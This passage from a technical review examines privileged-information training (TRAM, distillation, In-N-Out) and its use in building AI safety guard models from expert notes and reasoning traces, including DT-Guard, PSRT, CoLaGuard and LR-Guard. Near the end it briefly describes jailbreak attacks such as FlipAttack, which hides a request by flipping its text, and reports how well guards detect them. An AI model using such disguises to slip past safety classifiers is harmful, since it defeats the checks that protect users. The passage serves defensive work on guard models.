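| Real records of the labelling | 64.9 | 80.5 | 59.7 | 53.3 |
| A marker on every wrong label | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.4 | 53.6 |
| The training label itself | 38.3 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| The marker, plus the label if it is wrong | 67.8 | 89.3 | 67.4 | 56.5 |

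The real records helped on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-PI, where each label has its own record, but not on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, where the available records are averages over batches of images and provide little information about any one label.

Using the label itself as x* badly hurt performance. The training head could copy the label from x*, so φ did not need to learn anything from the images. The best x* let the head do this only when the label was wrong. Nobody has such an x* in practice, because anyone who knew which labels were wrong could correct them.

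An expert's note that only restates the verdict also reveals the label, so feeding it to TRAM's training head could ruin a guard model. Annotator identities and times are safer, and most labelling companies already record them. This information should help less once experts have corrected the labels.

TRAM also does not help a linear activation probe. Training the probe does not change the chatbot activations it reads, so there is no φ to protect, and the deployment head trains exactly as an ordinary probe would.

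Distillation did not benefit from the same records. On CIFAR-10H, a student reached 45.4% when its teacher had the real records, compared with 47.9% when the teacher had no records and 55.0% with ordinary training. One reason may be that a teacher that has fitted wrong labels passes them on to its student.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then added a different random vector to each example's real records. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. On CIFAR-10N, TRAM had shown no gain with the real records alone, but with the random vectors it beat ordinary training by 3.3 points. A random vector contains no information about the annotator or the image, but it identifies the example, so the training head can use it to memorise a wrong label without involving φ.

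A larger training head improved accuracy because it memorised more through x*. Enlarging φ also helped, until φ began to memorise the wrong labels directly from the images. Guard models have billions of parameters, so they may make little use of x*.

Some methods deal with wrong labels without any x*. Sparse over-parameterisation, for example, learns a separate correction for each training label. It reached 87.9% on CIFAR-10N, compared with 83.9% for TRAM with random vectors, and the two together reached 88.5%. On CIFAR-10H, where the records were better, TRAM with random vectors reached 66.8% and sparse over-parameterisation 59.2%. *Pi-DUAL* (2023) later used x* to tell correct labels from wrong ones.

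### Clicks, purchases and the most predictive features

An online shop wants to put the products a customer will buy at the top of its rankings. Its logs show which products earlier customers clicked, but it has to rank the products for each new customer before that customer clicks. Similarly, a safety classifier has to score a command before its outcome appears in the log.

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, studied distillation for ranking tasks. They began with three public collections of search queries and documents, and set aside the features most correlated with the label as the privileged features x*. Only 2.5% to 8.8% of the training queries had a document labelled relevant. They treated the rest as unlabelled and used a teacher to supply scores for them.

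The table shows NDCG@8, which measures how well the first eight documents are ranked and gives the most credit for relevant documents near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training | Yahoo | Istella | Web30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher reads x | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher reads x* | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher reads both | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

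The teacher that reads only x is a good control because its student has the same unlabelled examples and the same two stages of training. Adding x* improved the scores by 0.044, 0.015 and 0.011. Yang and colleagues chose the best stage of training by its score on the test data, which inflates all the scores, but they did this for every method.

On two of the three collections, a student whose teacher was given only the privileged features (x*) performed worse than a student trained without a teacher. Those features alone were not enough to make good predictions, and the student learned to reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

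Yang and colleagues also used Amazon's logs, where x was the text of the query and the product title. In the next table, a model with no teacher has a score of 1.

| x* | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the customer clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the customer added it to the basket | 2.292 | 1.073 |
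| All three, from separate teachers | – | 1.112 |

The teacher that knew about the basket was the best of the teachers, but its student was not the best of the three students. The students' scores are very close, though, and were published without any measure of variation between runs. Yang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on public data, in which x contained all the original features and x* was an artificial feature whose agreement with the label they could adjust. As x* became more predictive, the student improved at first and then got worse, as the variance argument for distillation would suggest.

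Most of the teachers' improvement did not carry over to their students. Giving the teacher click data more than doubled its score, but its student scored only about 5% better than a student whose teacher had no x*. A model trained without a teacher, first to predict clicks and then to predict purchases, scored 1.077, so using x* as an extra prediction target worked about as well as giving it to a teacher.

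### The role of unlabelled examples

Yang and colleagues analysed a linear version of the problem. The label is a sum of a part that depends on x, a part that depends on hidden factors, and noise. The privileged features record some or all of the hidden factors and are independent of x. Let d and d* be the numbers of ordinary and privileged features, n the number of labelled examples and m the number of unlabelled ones. Let a² be the variance in the label that x* accounts for, and s² the variance that neither x nor x* accounts for. Ordinary regression on x has an expected squared error in its weights of

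$$\frac{d\,(s^2 + a^2)}{n - d - 1},$$

and a student trained on the teacher's predictions has an error of about

$$\frac{d\,s^2}{n - d - d^* - 1} + \frac{d\,a^2}{n + m - d - 1}.$$

The part of the label that comes from x* is noise to the student. The teacher can reproduce that part on unlabelled examples too, so the student averages that noise over n labelled and m unlabelled examples instead of only the n labelled ones.

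For instance, with 50 ordinary features, 10 privileged ones, 200 labelled examples, s² = 1 and a² = 3, ordinary regression has an error of 1.34. The student's error is 0.37 with 10,000 unlabelled examples and 1.37 with none, slightly worse than ordinary regression. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) worked out the case without unlabelled examples and concluded that the published improvement comes largely from the extra data.

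The extra data helps only if it includes x*. In the Yahoo, Istella and Web30k experiments, using a teacher without x* to score the same unlabelled queries brought almost no improvement. Logs of an AI agent's actions often contain unlabelled data with x*, since they record an outcome for every action but an expert's verdict for only a few.

The formula does not explain the shopping-basket result, because it penalises the number of privileged features, through d*, but not their predictive power. If one feature becomes more predictive while everything else stays the same, variance moves from s² to a² and the student's error falls. The formula does show why a trainer should not add many weak privileged features when labels are scarce.

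### Re-running the published experiments

Provodin and colleagues also went back to the experiments that had introduced generalized distillation and TRAM, and changed the conditions.

Distillation's advantage shrank as the amount of training data grew. In the simulation where x* is an example's exact distance from the true boundary, 200 training examples gave 95% accuracy with distillation and 87% without. With 1,000 examples, accuracy was 95% and 94%, and with 2,000 it was equal. Where x* identified the three features that matter, the advantage was gone by 5,000 examples.

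In the original experiment with low-resolution handwritten digits, training stopped after 50 passes through the data. The student was ahead at that point, but its lead disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models for longer. The student had also needed a teacher trained for 50 passes, so its total training in the original experiment was twice that of the models it was compared with.

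Another experiment predicted the forces at a robot arm's seven joints. The original code divided the teacher's predictions by the temperature, so a higher temperature moved every target towards zero. Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with a constant zero and got the best student of all, so the reported improvement had come from shrinking the targets.

TRAM was tested in a re-run of a simulation in which 70% of the labels follow a sine curve and the other 30% are random numbers between −1 and 1. The random labels average zero, so the best prediction from x is 0.7 times the sine curve. TRAM learned this curve sooner than an ordinary network, which caught up with longer training. TRAM did just as well when x*, the information available only in training, was replaced with zeros, so its faster learning came from the two-headed design.

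Provodin and colleagues also object that TRAM does not recover the original sine curve, and so does not "explain away" the noise. The dispute is partly about wording, since Collier and colleagues claimed a good fit to the average label, which is the flattened curve.

The result with zeros is a stronger objection, but it comes from a simulation with a single input. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues kept the two-headed design and changed only x*, accuracy on the CIFAR-10H image dataset ranged from 38.3% to 67.8%, so the design alone cannot explain the differences.

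The two groups also interpret one ImageNet result differently. When Collier and colleagues cut the network's parameters by 75%, TRAM's advantage shrank. They concluded that TRAM helps only networks large enough to memorise wrong labels. Provodin and colleagues suspect that the full-size network had not finished training, which would favour the design that learns faster. Running TRAM with zeros on ImageNet, with longer training, would help decide between these explanations.

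### Four large datasets

Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried both methods on four real datasets, with ten random starts for each model. The first two rows of the table show a ranking measure on which chance performance is 0 and perfect performance is 100, and the last two show accuracy.

| Task | x* | Ordinary training | TRAM | Distillation | Model that keeps x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will buy | Clicks and baskets | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
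| Heart disease | Age, income and similar data | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 67.4 |
| Hazardous asteroids | Some of the asteroid's properties | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | Some of the medical data | 69.1 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

Neither method improved on ordinary training on any task, and TRAM lost 2.5 points on the last one. In every case x* was useful to a model that still had it at test time, so having informative x* is not enough to guarantee an improvement from either method.

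These results are strong evidence against expecting a benefit by default, but they leave some conditions untested. Three of the datasets contain about 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 examples, and the fourth is also large. In theory, privileged information mainly reduces the number of examples a learner needs, so it should help little when examples are plentiful. Provodin and colleagues did not repeat these tests on small subsets or give the distilled students unlabelled data. Their x* also did not describe the labelling process, and TRAM had its largest gains with x* that did.

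These four experiments roughly match the situation of a safety team with a million machine-labelled prompts, but they leave the question open for a team with 300 conversations annotated by a nuclear expert.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

Doubts about whether x* causes the reported improvements are older than TRAM. Provodin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Serra-Toro, Traver and Pla, in which SVM+ with randomly generated privileged features gave the same results as an ordinary SVM. Researchers have to rule out several other causes before crediting x* with an improvement.

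| Control | What it excludes | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Give all models the same labels and the same unlabelled examples | Better labels or more data | Search rankings |
| Train every model until it stops improving, and count the teacher's training | A head start | Handwritten digits |
| Replace x* with zeros, or use a teacher without x* | The design or the extra stage of training | TRAM simulation, CIFAR-10H |
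| Shuffle x* among examples with the same label | Name tags and other effects of having any x* | Random vectors in TRAM |
| Repeat with several random seeds | Luck | Small gains everywhere |

Replacing the notes with zeros and shuffling them between conversations help separate different sources of improvement. Suppose a team trains a guard model on 2,000 conversations with expert notes. In this invented example, recall at 1% false positives is 60% with ordinary training, 63% with zeros for notes, 65% with shuffled notes and 66% with the real ones. Of the 6-point gain from "using expert notes", 3 points would come from the design, 2 from giving the network something to memorise with, and only 1 from matching each note to its own conversation.

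The number of seeds a team needs depends on the size of the gain it wants to detect. On CIFAR-10H, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so two single runs of the same method would typically differ by about 2 points. With five runs of each method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.95 points, and with 20 runs about 0.47. Collier and colleagues used 20 runs, so TRAM's gain of 3.1 points over ordinary training is very unlikely to be luck. A gain of half a point could not have been distinguished from random variation. Running more seeds does not correct for an unusual test set, so a team should also vary which conversations it holds out.

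The comparison should cover several training-set sizes. If the benefit disappears between 500 and 5,000 examples, the team can compare the price of 500 expert notes with that of 4,500 more labels.

### When the new cases are different

Users bring new topics, languages and tricks to a chatbot, so a safety classifier has to work under distribution shift. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compares how two uses of extra information affect accuracy on test cases from a new distribution. The model either receives the information as an input or is trained to predict it. Using it as an input is not privileged learning, because the model still needs the information when deployed, but a teacher model could use it this way.

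They used three tasks with few labels and many unlabelled examples.

- In photographs of celebrities, the model predicts gender. The extra information is seven attributes, such as make-up or a beard, and the new cases are people wearing hats.
- In satellite images of the American Midwest, the model detects cropland. The extra information is the location and measurements of vegetation from other light frequencies. The labelled images come from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the new ones from Indiana and Kentucky.
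- In satellite measurements from around the world, the model names the type of land cover. The extra information is climate data, and the new cases are in Africa.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on familiar cases and then on new ones, averaged over five trials.

| Use of the extra information | Celebrities | Cropland | Land cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 / 72.6 | 94.5 / 90.3 | 75.9 / 58.3 |
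| As an input | 92.4 / 77.4 | 95.3 / 84.2 | 76.6 / 54.8 |
| As a prediction target | 94.0 / 77.7 | 95.1 / 91.6 | 72.5 / 61.0 |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 93.4 / 79.4 | 95.5 / 91.9 | 77.4 / 61.5 |

Using the extra information as an input improved accuracy on familiar cases in all three tasks but reduced accuracy on new cases in the satellite tasks. Much of the reduction in the cropland task came from the location data. Coordinates helped the model classify land between labelled places in Iowa, but not land in Kentucky. When vegetation data was the only extra input, accuracy on the new states was 1.5 points higher than with no extra information.

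Using the extra information as a prediction target improved accuracy on new cases in every task, but in the land-cover task it lowered accuracy on familiar cases by 3.4 points.

In-N-Out combines the two in three steps.

1. Train a teacher that reads x and the extra information, and let it label the unlabelled examples from the familiar distribution.
2. Train a student to predict the extra information from x, using unlabelled examples from both distributions.
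3. Train the student further on the true labels and the teacher's labels.

The student takes only x as input, so it could serve as a safety classifier. The teacher never labels unfamiliar cases, where using the extra information might lead to errors.

Xie and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for using x* as a target. They assume that x affects the label only through a small number k of underlying features,

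$$w = Bx, \qquad y = \theta\cdot w + \eta\cdot u + \text{noise}, \qquad x^* = Aw + Cu,$$

where u stands for factors that x does not reveal. By learning to predict x* from plenty of unlabelled data, the student finds the k features. It then needs its labelled examples only to estimate k weights, whereas ordinary training has to estimate one for each of the d numbers in x. If test cases resemble training cases, the excess error of linear regression is about d/n times the variance of the noise. With d = 500, n = 1,000 and a variance of 1, that is 0.5, and with k = 5 it is 0.005.

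They prove that the student's expected error on new cases is never higher than that of ordinary training, however the distributions of x and u change. The proof assumes that the model is linear, that unlimited unlabelled data is available from both distributions, and that the relations above stay the same. It also assumes that x* reflects every underlying feature that x contributes to the label.

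For a safety classifier, the last requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose experts' notes describe the user's apparent intent but never how dangerous the substance is. A student that learns to predict these notes may discard the names of substances, and there may be too few labelled examples for it to learn to use them.

The unlabelled data also has to include the new cases. In a smaller version of the land-cover experiment, Xie and colleagues trained the student to predict climate, keeping the number of examples fixed but varying where they came from. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% when the examples came from outside Africa, 59.3% when they came from Africa, and 59.8% with a mixture. The uncertainty was about a percentage point or more either way, so this evidence is only suggestive.

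### When notes can stand in for labels

*Unsupervised domain adaptation by learning using privileged information* (2023) addresses the case where a trainer has labels for an old domain but none for the new one. Ordinary adaptation methods generally need the inputs to overlap, so messages in the new domain must resemble some of the labelled ones. When training also uses the notes (x*), the overlap can be in the notes instead.

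A short calculation shows when this works. For a message x in the new domain, the probability of harm is an average over the notes that could accompany it:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_{x^*} P_{\text{new}}(x^* \mid x)\; P_{\text{old}}(y = 1 \mid x^*).$$

The trainer can learn the first factor from new messages with notes and the second from old notes with labels. The equation holds under three conditions:

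- Every kind of note that occurs in the new domain also occurs in the old one.
- A given note implies the same probability of harm in both domains.
- Once the note is known, the text adds nothing further about harm.

Suppose an operator has labelled English messages and wants a classifier for Swahili. Its experts fill in a short checklist for each message. In the English data, 1% of messages that ask only for general facts are harmful, along with 30% of those that ask how long symptoms take to appear, and 95% of those that ask how to avoid detection. Annotators then complete the checklist for 10,000 Swahili messages without judging whether any is harmful. If messages with a certain wording fall into the three groups 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the correct score for that wording is

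$$0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.22.$$

The two languages need not share a single word.

The method fails if Swahili-speaking criminals use a scheme that no English checklist describes, because the old data gives no probability for it. It also fails if questions about delayed symptoms come mainly from poisoners in one language and from nursing students in the other. The operator can check for both problems by having experts label a few hundred Swahili messages and comparing the rates of harm for each checklist answer between the two languages.

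Many ordinary notes fail the condition on the text. With a note that reads "not my field, unsure", for example, the text still reveals a great deal about whether the message is harmful. A note that settles whether the message is harmful meets the condition, but writing one takes as much expertise as labelling the message.

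## Experiments: guard models trained on reasoning traces and run without them

A language model can write a reasoning trace for every message in a large training set, and each trace costs far less than an expert's note. Traces are therefore the easiest kind of privileged information to collect in bulk, and several teams have trained guard models on them since 2025.

Unlike a label, a reasoning trace includes the evidence for the verdict, such as the detail in a request that points to an intention to harm. But writing a trace for each new message takes too long. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports that ARBITER, a guard that argues for a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before it decides, takes 9.8 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100 processor. When it processes 50 prompts at a time, the average is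 0.66 seconds per prompt.

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) published the traces that many later projects reuse. They attached about 460,000 reasoning steps to 127,000 training examples. They fine-tuned models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to write reasoning steps before giving a verdict, then trained them further on hard examples. The largest model beat Llama Guard 3, a guard of the same size that does not reason, by 20.84% in average F1.

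The two guards also had different training data, so reasoning may explain only part of that lead. GuardReasoner's training data is closer to that of WildGuard, another guard that does not reason. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) count about 87,000 examples that GuardReasoner's training set takes from WildGuard's. In *PSRT*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured average F1 on five benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless prompts. The largest GuardReasoner scored 0.851, WildGuard 0.833 and Llama Guard 3 0.740.

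### DT-Guard's three stages

Liu and colleagues, who developed DT-Guard, tested in more detail which examples should have traces. GLM-5.1, the large model that did the relabelling, wrote a trace, the intent, the risk category and the verdict for each example. After the relabelling, they balanced the verdicts and risk categories. The final training set had 811,897 examples: 450,000 safe, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline. The student was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

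Each label that DT-Guard writes depends on the ones before it, so without a trace the probability of the whole answer is

$$p(\text{intent} \mid x)\;\, p(\text{category} \mid x, \text{intent})\;\, p(\text{safety} \mid x, \text{intent}, \text{category}).$$

The intent label is in effect a one-word trace that DT-Guard still writes when deployed.

Training has three stages.

1. Fine-tune the student on a mixture of examples. In some, the target output is a trace followed by the labels, and in others it is the labels alone.
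2. Run the student three times on each training example. Fine-tune it further on the examples it got wrong all three times, with traces in the target output.
3. Take the examples it got right once or twice, and pair a correct output y⁺ with an incorrect one y⁻. Then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

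Here p_ref is a fixed reference model and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when training makes the correct output more likely, relative to the reference, than the incorrect one.

The table shows average F1 over ten benchmarks of prompts and seven of responses. Every version answered without a trace.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
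| With intent labels | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| Intent labels, traces on every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Intent labels, traces on a random half | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Intent labels, traces on all borderline examples and half the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| The same, after hard-case training | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| The same, after preference training | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |

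### Why traces on every example lowered the score

Liu and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.856 to 0.828 to a mismatch of format. If the target output is a trace r followed by the labels y, the training loss is

$$-\log p(r \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, r).$$

When deployed, the guard has to produce y directly from x, so p(y | x) is what matters. If every training example has a trace, the guard is never trained on that step. Most of the loss also comes from predicting the wording of the trace. With 200 reasoning tokens and 10 label tokens, for example, about 95% of the terms in the sum come from the reasoning.

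The result for the random half only partly fits this explanation. That version was trained on about 400,000 examples in the label-only format, which should be plenty to learn it, yet it scored 0.016 below the version without traces. Learning to write traces may have used up some of the student's limited capacity, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

Some of the loss may also come from a shift in the student's boundary between safe and unsafe. HarmBench's prompts are all harmful, so F1 on them depends only on recall. Training with traces on every example lowered that score from 0.995 to 0.805, which means recall fell from 99% to 67%. This benchmark accounts for more than half of the fall in the prompt average.

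On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, F1 rose from 0.768 to 0.813. False alarms are the usual problem on this benchmark, and a guard that Chegini and colleagues tested flagged 25% of its harmless messages. Both changes would follow if the student had become less likely to answer "unsafe". In that case, an operator could recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold, but we can't tell how much from F1 at a single threshold.

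### The gain from giving traces to borderline examples

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces help if trainers add them to the right examples. They base this on a score that rose from 0.856 without traces to 0.860 with traces on all borderline examples and half of the others. They report no repeated runs, so we cannot tell how often a gain of 0.004 would arise by chance.

On prompts, average F1 fell from 0.863 to 0.859, but some benchmarks changed much more, including Sorry-Bench, which fell by 0.096, and XSTest, which rose by 0.062. On responses, average F1 rose by 0.012 and scores improved on six of the seven benchmarks, so the improvement on responses is more credible than it looks from the overall average.

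The comparison with the random half is harder to explain. That version already had traces for about half of the borderline examples, so giving traces to all of them changed only about 22,000 examples, less than 3% of the training set, yet average F1 rose by 0.020. Either traces on borderline examples are unusually valuable, or scores vary a good deal between training runs.

Another possible cause is that the label-only training examples never included the verdict "borderline", which would be the case if each example appeared in only one format. The student would then have learned to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" whenever it ran without a trace, which suits benchmarks that use only those two labels. Counting how often each version output "borderline" on the test data would show whether this happened.

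### Difficulty for the annotator and difficulty for the student

An example is "borderline" when runs of GLM-5.1, the annotating model, disagree about it. The later stages instead measure difficulty by the student's own errors. Giving traces to borderline examples therefore depends on a version of the shared-difficulty assumption, that a trace helps a small model most on the messages where runs of a large model, which reasons before it answers, disagree.

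The label also records GLM-5.1's uncertainty incompletely, because GLM-5.1 judged an example three more times only if its first verdict contradicted the dataset's label. If GLM-5.1 would call a message unsafe in half of its runs, its first verdict has a 50% chance of contradicting the dataset's label, and the next three verdicts then have a 75% chance of splitting. Such a message becomes borderline only 37.5% of the time, and half the time it keeps its original label without further checks.

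The student's errors are a more direct measure, but three runs give only a rough estimate. If the student gets an example right 90% of the time, it still has a 27% chance of making at least one error in three runs. The outputs in the preference pairs also contain traces, so the student evidently reasoned during these runs, though it will not reason when deployed. The later stages might therefore skip an example that the student can judge correctly only with a trace, because it would count as mastered.

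Liu and colleagues do not say how many borderline examples the student also got wrong, though they could calculate this from data they already have. A fuller test would add traces in the first stage to the examples the student gets wrong without reasoning, and compare the result with adding them to borderline examples.

DT-Guard's final score is 0.027 above the labels-only version's. Intent labels added 0.005, the choice of examples for traces 0.004, hard-case training 0.004 and preference training 0.014. Preference training used traces, but no version applied it to outputs without them, so its gain may come from practice on examples the student gets right inconsistently rather than from the traces. To separate the two causes, the team could put the version with intent labels through hard-case and preference training without any traces.

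### Reasoning in use and strict thresholds

Dropping traces has advantages besides speed. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner's data and tested it on nine safety benchmarks, either having it write a reasoning trace first or having it answer at once. They calculated its score from the probabilities it gave to the words "Safe" and "Unsafe".

The table gives averages in per cent, weighted by the size of each benchmark.

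| Model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, no reasoning | 80.0 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Before fine-tuning, with reasoning | 77.7 | 29.5 | 55.1 |
| After fine-tuning, no reasoning | 76.9 | 40.0 | 62.6 |
| After fine-tuning, with reasoning | 80.6 | 13.8 | 46.0 |

Reasoning made the fine-tuned guard more accurate at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, but greatly reduced its recall at a 1% false positive rate. Three larger reasoning models also lost recall at that rate, without any fine-tuning on safety data. QwQ-32B's recall, for example, fell from 31.7% without reasoning to 8.1% with it.

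The cause is overconfidence. With reasoning, the fine-tuned guard gave most messages a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of harmful messages and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones, or 153 in every 1,000. An operator who can accept only 10 false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages must raise the threshold, but a threshold high enough to remove the other 143 also removed most of the correct alarms.

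Chegini and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the reasoning by interrupting it after each token and reading the score. In one case, the probability assigned to a harmless message being unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability also rose steadily as the trace grew longer.

A simple account of this is that the model commits itself to one trace out of many it could have written. Its score is then p(unsafe | x, r) for that trace r, whereas a threshold works best on the average over all traces,

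$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = E_r\big[p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)\big].$$

Suppose 60% of the traces a model might write about a harmful message end in "unsafe", and 20% do for a harmless one. Averaging the scores from many traces gives about 0.6 and 0.2, which ranks the two messages correctly. With only one trace per message, each score is close to 0 or 1, so one in five such harmless messages scores as high as the most obviously harmful ones.

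Chegini and colleagues did not test this account, but it suggests another way to train on traces. A trainer could have a teacher reason about each example several times and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the student's target. GLM-5.1's three extra verdicts on each disputed example would have allowed a rough version of this, but DT-Guard's training reduced every split vote to the label "borderline".

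Chegini and colleagues also tried an ensemble, which averages a model's scores with and without reasoning. It worked well at detecting answers that contradict their source documents. On a set of questions about Covid, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the ensemble. The ensemble made little difference on the safety benchmarks, where it changed the recall of five models that had not been fine-tuned by between −3.1 and +1.3 percentage points compared with no reasoning. The paper gives no ensemble result for the fine-tuned safety guard. Using an ensemble also requires the model to write a reasoning trace for every message.

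### What the 40% result implies about training

The guard that reached 40.0% was trained on reasoning traces, not on labels alone. The paper's appendix describes a single fine-tuned safety model, trained for three passes on examples that all had traces, and the main results test it with and without reasoning. The gap between 40.0% and 13.8% therefore measures the effect of reasoning when the guard is run, and does not show whether traces are better or worse than labels as training material.

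When the model ran without reasoning, fine-tuning raised its recall at a 1% false positive rate from 31.8% to 40.0%. So a guard whose training examples all include reasoning traces can improve at a strict threshold even if it never writes a trace in use. But the examples also included labels, and Chegini and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the labels alone, which might have raised recall as much or more.

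The same fine-tuning lowered accuracy without reasoning from 80.0% to 76.9%, but the model still improved at a strict threshold. DT-Guard's F1 similarly fell when it was trained with traces on every example, so that fall does not establish that it would catch fewer harmful messages at a 1% false positive rate.

### One fixed set of vectors for every message

Other teams replace the written trace with something the guard can process faster. Zhao and colleagues do this in three steps with a method they call PSRT, for "prefilled safe reasoning trace".

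1. Fine-tune a model to write a trace and then a verdict, or take an existing GuardReasoner model.
2. Convert each word of the training traces into the vector of numbers that the model uses for it. Average these vectors over all the traces, position by position, to get a sequence of 240 to 300 vectors. Then adjust the vectors, but not the model, so that the correct answer becomes as likely as possible when they follow the message.
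3. In use, place the vectors after each new message and compare the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

The guard can process all the vectors at once, so it needs a single pass instead of generating about 250 tokens one at a time. Across seven models and five mixed benchmarks, F1 fell by an average of 0.015. For the three GuardReasoner models, it fell by 0.010.

The vectors are the same for every message, so they cannot contain reasoning about any particular one. They act more like a fixed instruction. The small loss of F1 suggests that these guards could reach the verdict on most benchmark prompts without writing out their reasoning.

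Results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, were much less stable. On three kinds of jailbreak, PSRT raised the average detection rate of a Qwen model from 60.3% to 84.4% but lowered that of a Llama model from 72.7% to 60.6%. On FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping its text, PSRT raised the largest GuardReasoner's detection rate from 1.35% to 96.35% but lowered the middle-sized one's from 30.0% to 0.58%. The average F1 does not show these changes.

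Zhao and colleagues also removed each of the first two ingredients in turn. On the Qwen model, skipping the initial fine-tuning lowered jailbreak detection by 12 points on average, and starting the vectors without the averaged traces lowered it by 37. The initial fine-tuning teaches verdicts as well as traces, so the 12-point drop could come from losing either. The 37-point drop may only show that training needs a sensible starting point. Starting the vectors from the average of unrelated text would test whether the content of the traces matters.

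### Hidden states in place of words

The guard models in the next two papers compute something new for each message. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* trains a guard called CoLaGuard on written reasoning traces, then gradually replaces the written steps with latent ones. At each latent step, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. The 8-billion-parameter version matched the average F1 of the largest GuardReasoner with 12.9 times lower latency. According to the paper, a guard may inherit biases and gaps from the traces it was trained on, and these may be harder to detect once it no longer writes its reasoning.

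CoLaGuard still has to take its latent steps one after another. LR-Guard, whose teacher is ARBITER, avoids this by adding 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt and processing them all in one pass before it writes its verdict. Eight of the tokens are for the harmless reading, eight are for the harmful reading and 16 are for the comparison between them.

Training pushes the states at these positions towards those of the teacher. For each of the three parts, let h be a summary of the teacher's internal states while it reads its written reasoning, and z a summary of the student's states at the matching tokens. One term in the loss is

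$$\sum_{i}\big[1 - \cos(h_i, z_i)\big],$$

which is zero when each pair of summaries points in the same direction. Other terms train the student to match the teacher's probability of harm, to predict the true label, and to let a second module reconstruct the teacher's written reasoning.

When the teacher's verdict is wrong, the student does not imitate the teacher's probabilities or its comparison of the two readings, and the readings count for a quarter of their usual weight in training. This should limit how many of the teacher's mistakes the student learns, but it requires reliable labels.

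Islam, Alam and Surdeanu trained a separate version of their guard model, LR-Guard, on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. Averaged over three random seeds, LR-Guard's F1 was higher than its teacher's in six of the nine combinations. The differences ranged from −1.4 to +1.4 points and averaged +0.2. LR-Guard took 0.51 seconds per prompt, compared with 9.8 for the teacher, which made it 19.4 times faster. With 50 prompts at a time, it was 10.9 times faster.

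Another experiment tested whether the 32 tokens affect the verdict by replacing the states at those positions with states from another prompt that LR-Guard had classified correctly. When the two prompts had opposite labels, confidence in the correct answer generally fell, so the tokens do influence the verdict. When the prompts had the same label, confidence rose on average. That would be surprising if the tokens contained reasoning about the original prompt that the guard needed, so they may hold little more than a preliminary verdict.

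LR-Guard can also reconstruct the teacher's written reasoning on request. The reconstructions were close in meaning to the originals, with similarity scores between 0.83 and 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. But the module that writes them also has access to the prompt and could be generating much of the reasoning from scratch. An auditor therefore can't use a reconstruction to determine why LR-Guard reached its verdict, even if it closely matches the teacher's reasoning.

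### Comparisons with label-only training

A guard that matches its reasoning teacher may still be no better than one trained only on labels. *RealGuard* (2026) directly compares a guard trained by introducing latent reasoning in stages with a label-only version that had the same starting point and training settings. Averaged over three tasks, RealGuard's F1 was higher by 1.19 points with 1 billion parameters, 1.43 with 3 billion and 2.07 with 8 billion.

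RealGuard also does more computation in use than the label-only version, so the gain has at least two possible causes. RealGuard takes one latent step on an easy benchmark and up to four on a harder one, while the label-only version answers at once. Training the final latent set-up directly, instead of introducing it in stages, lowered F1 by 0.51, 0.38 and 1.05 points. That version still scored 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than label-only training, so the gradual transition from written to latent reasoning accounts for at most about half of the gain.

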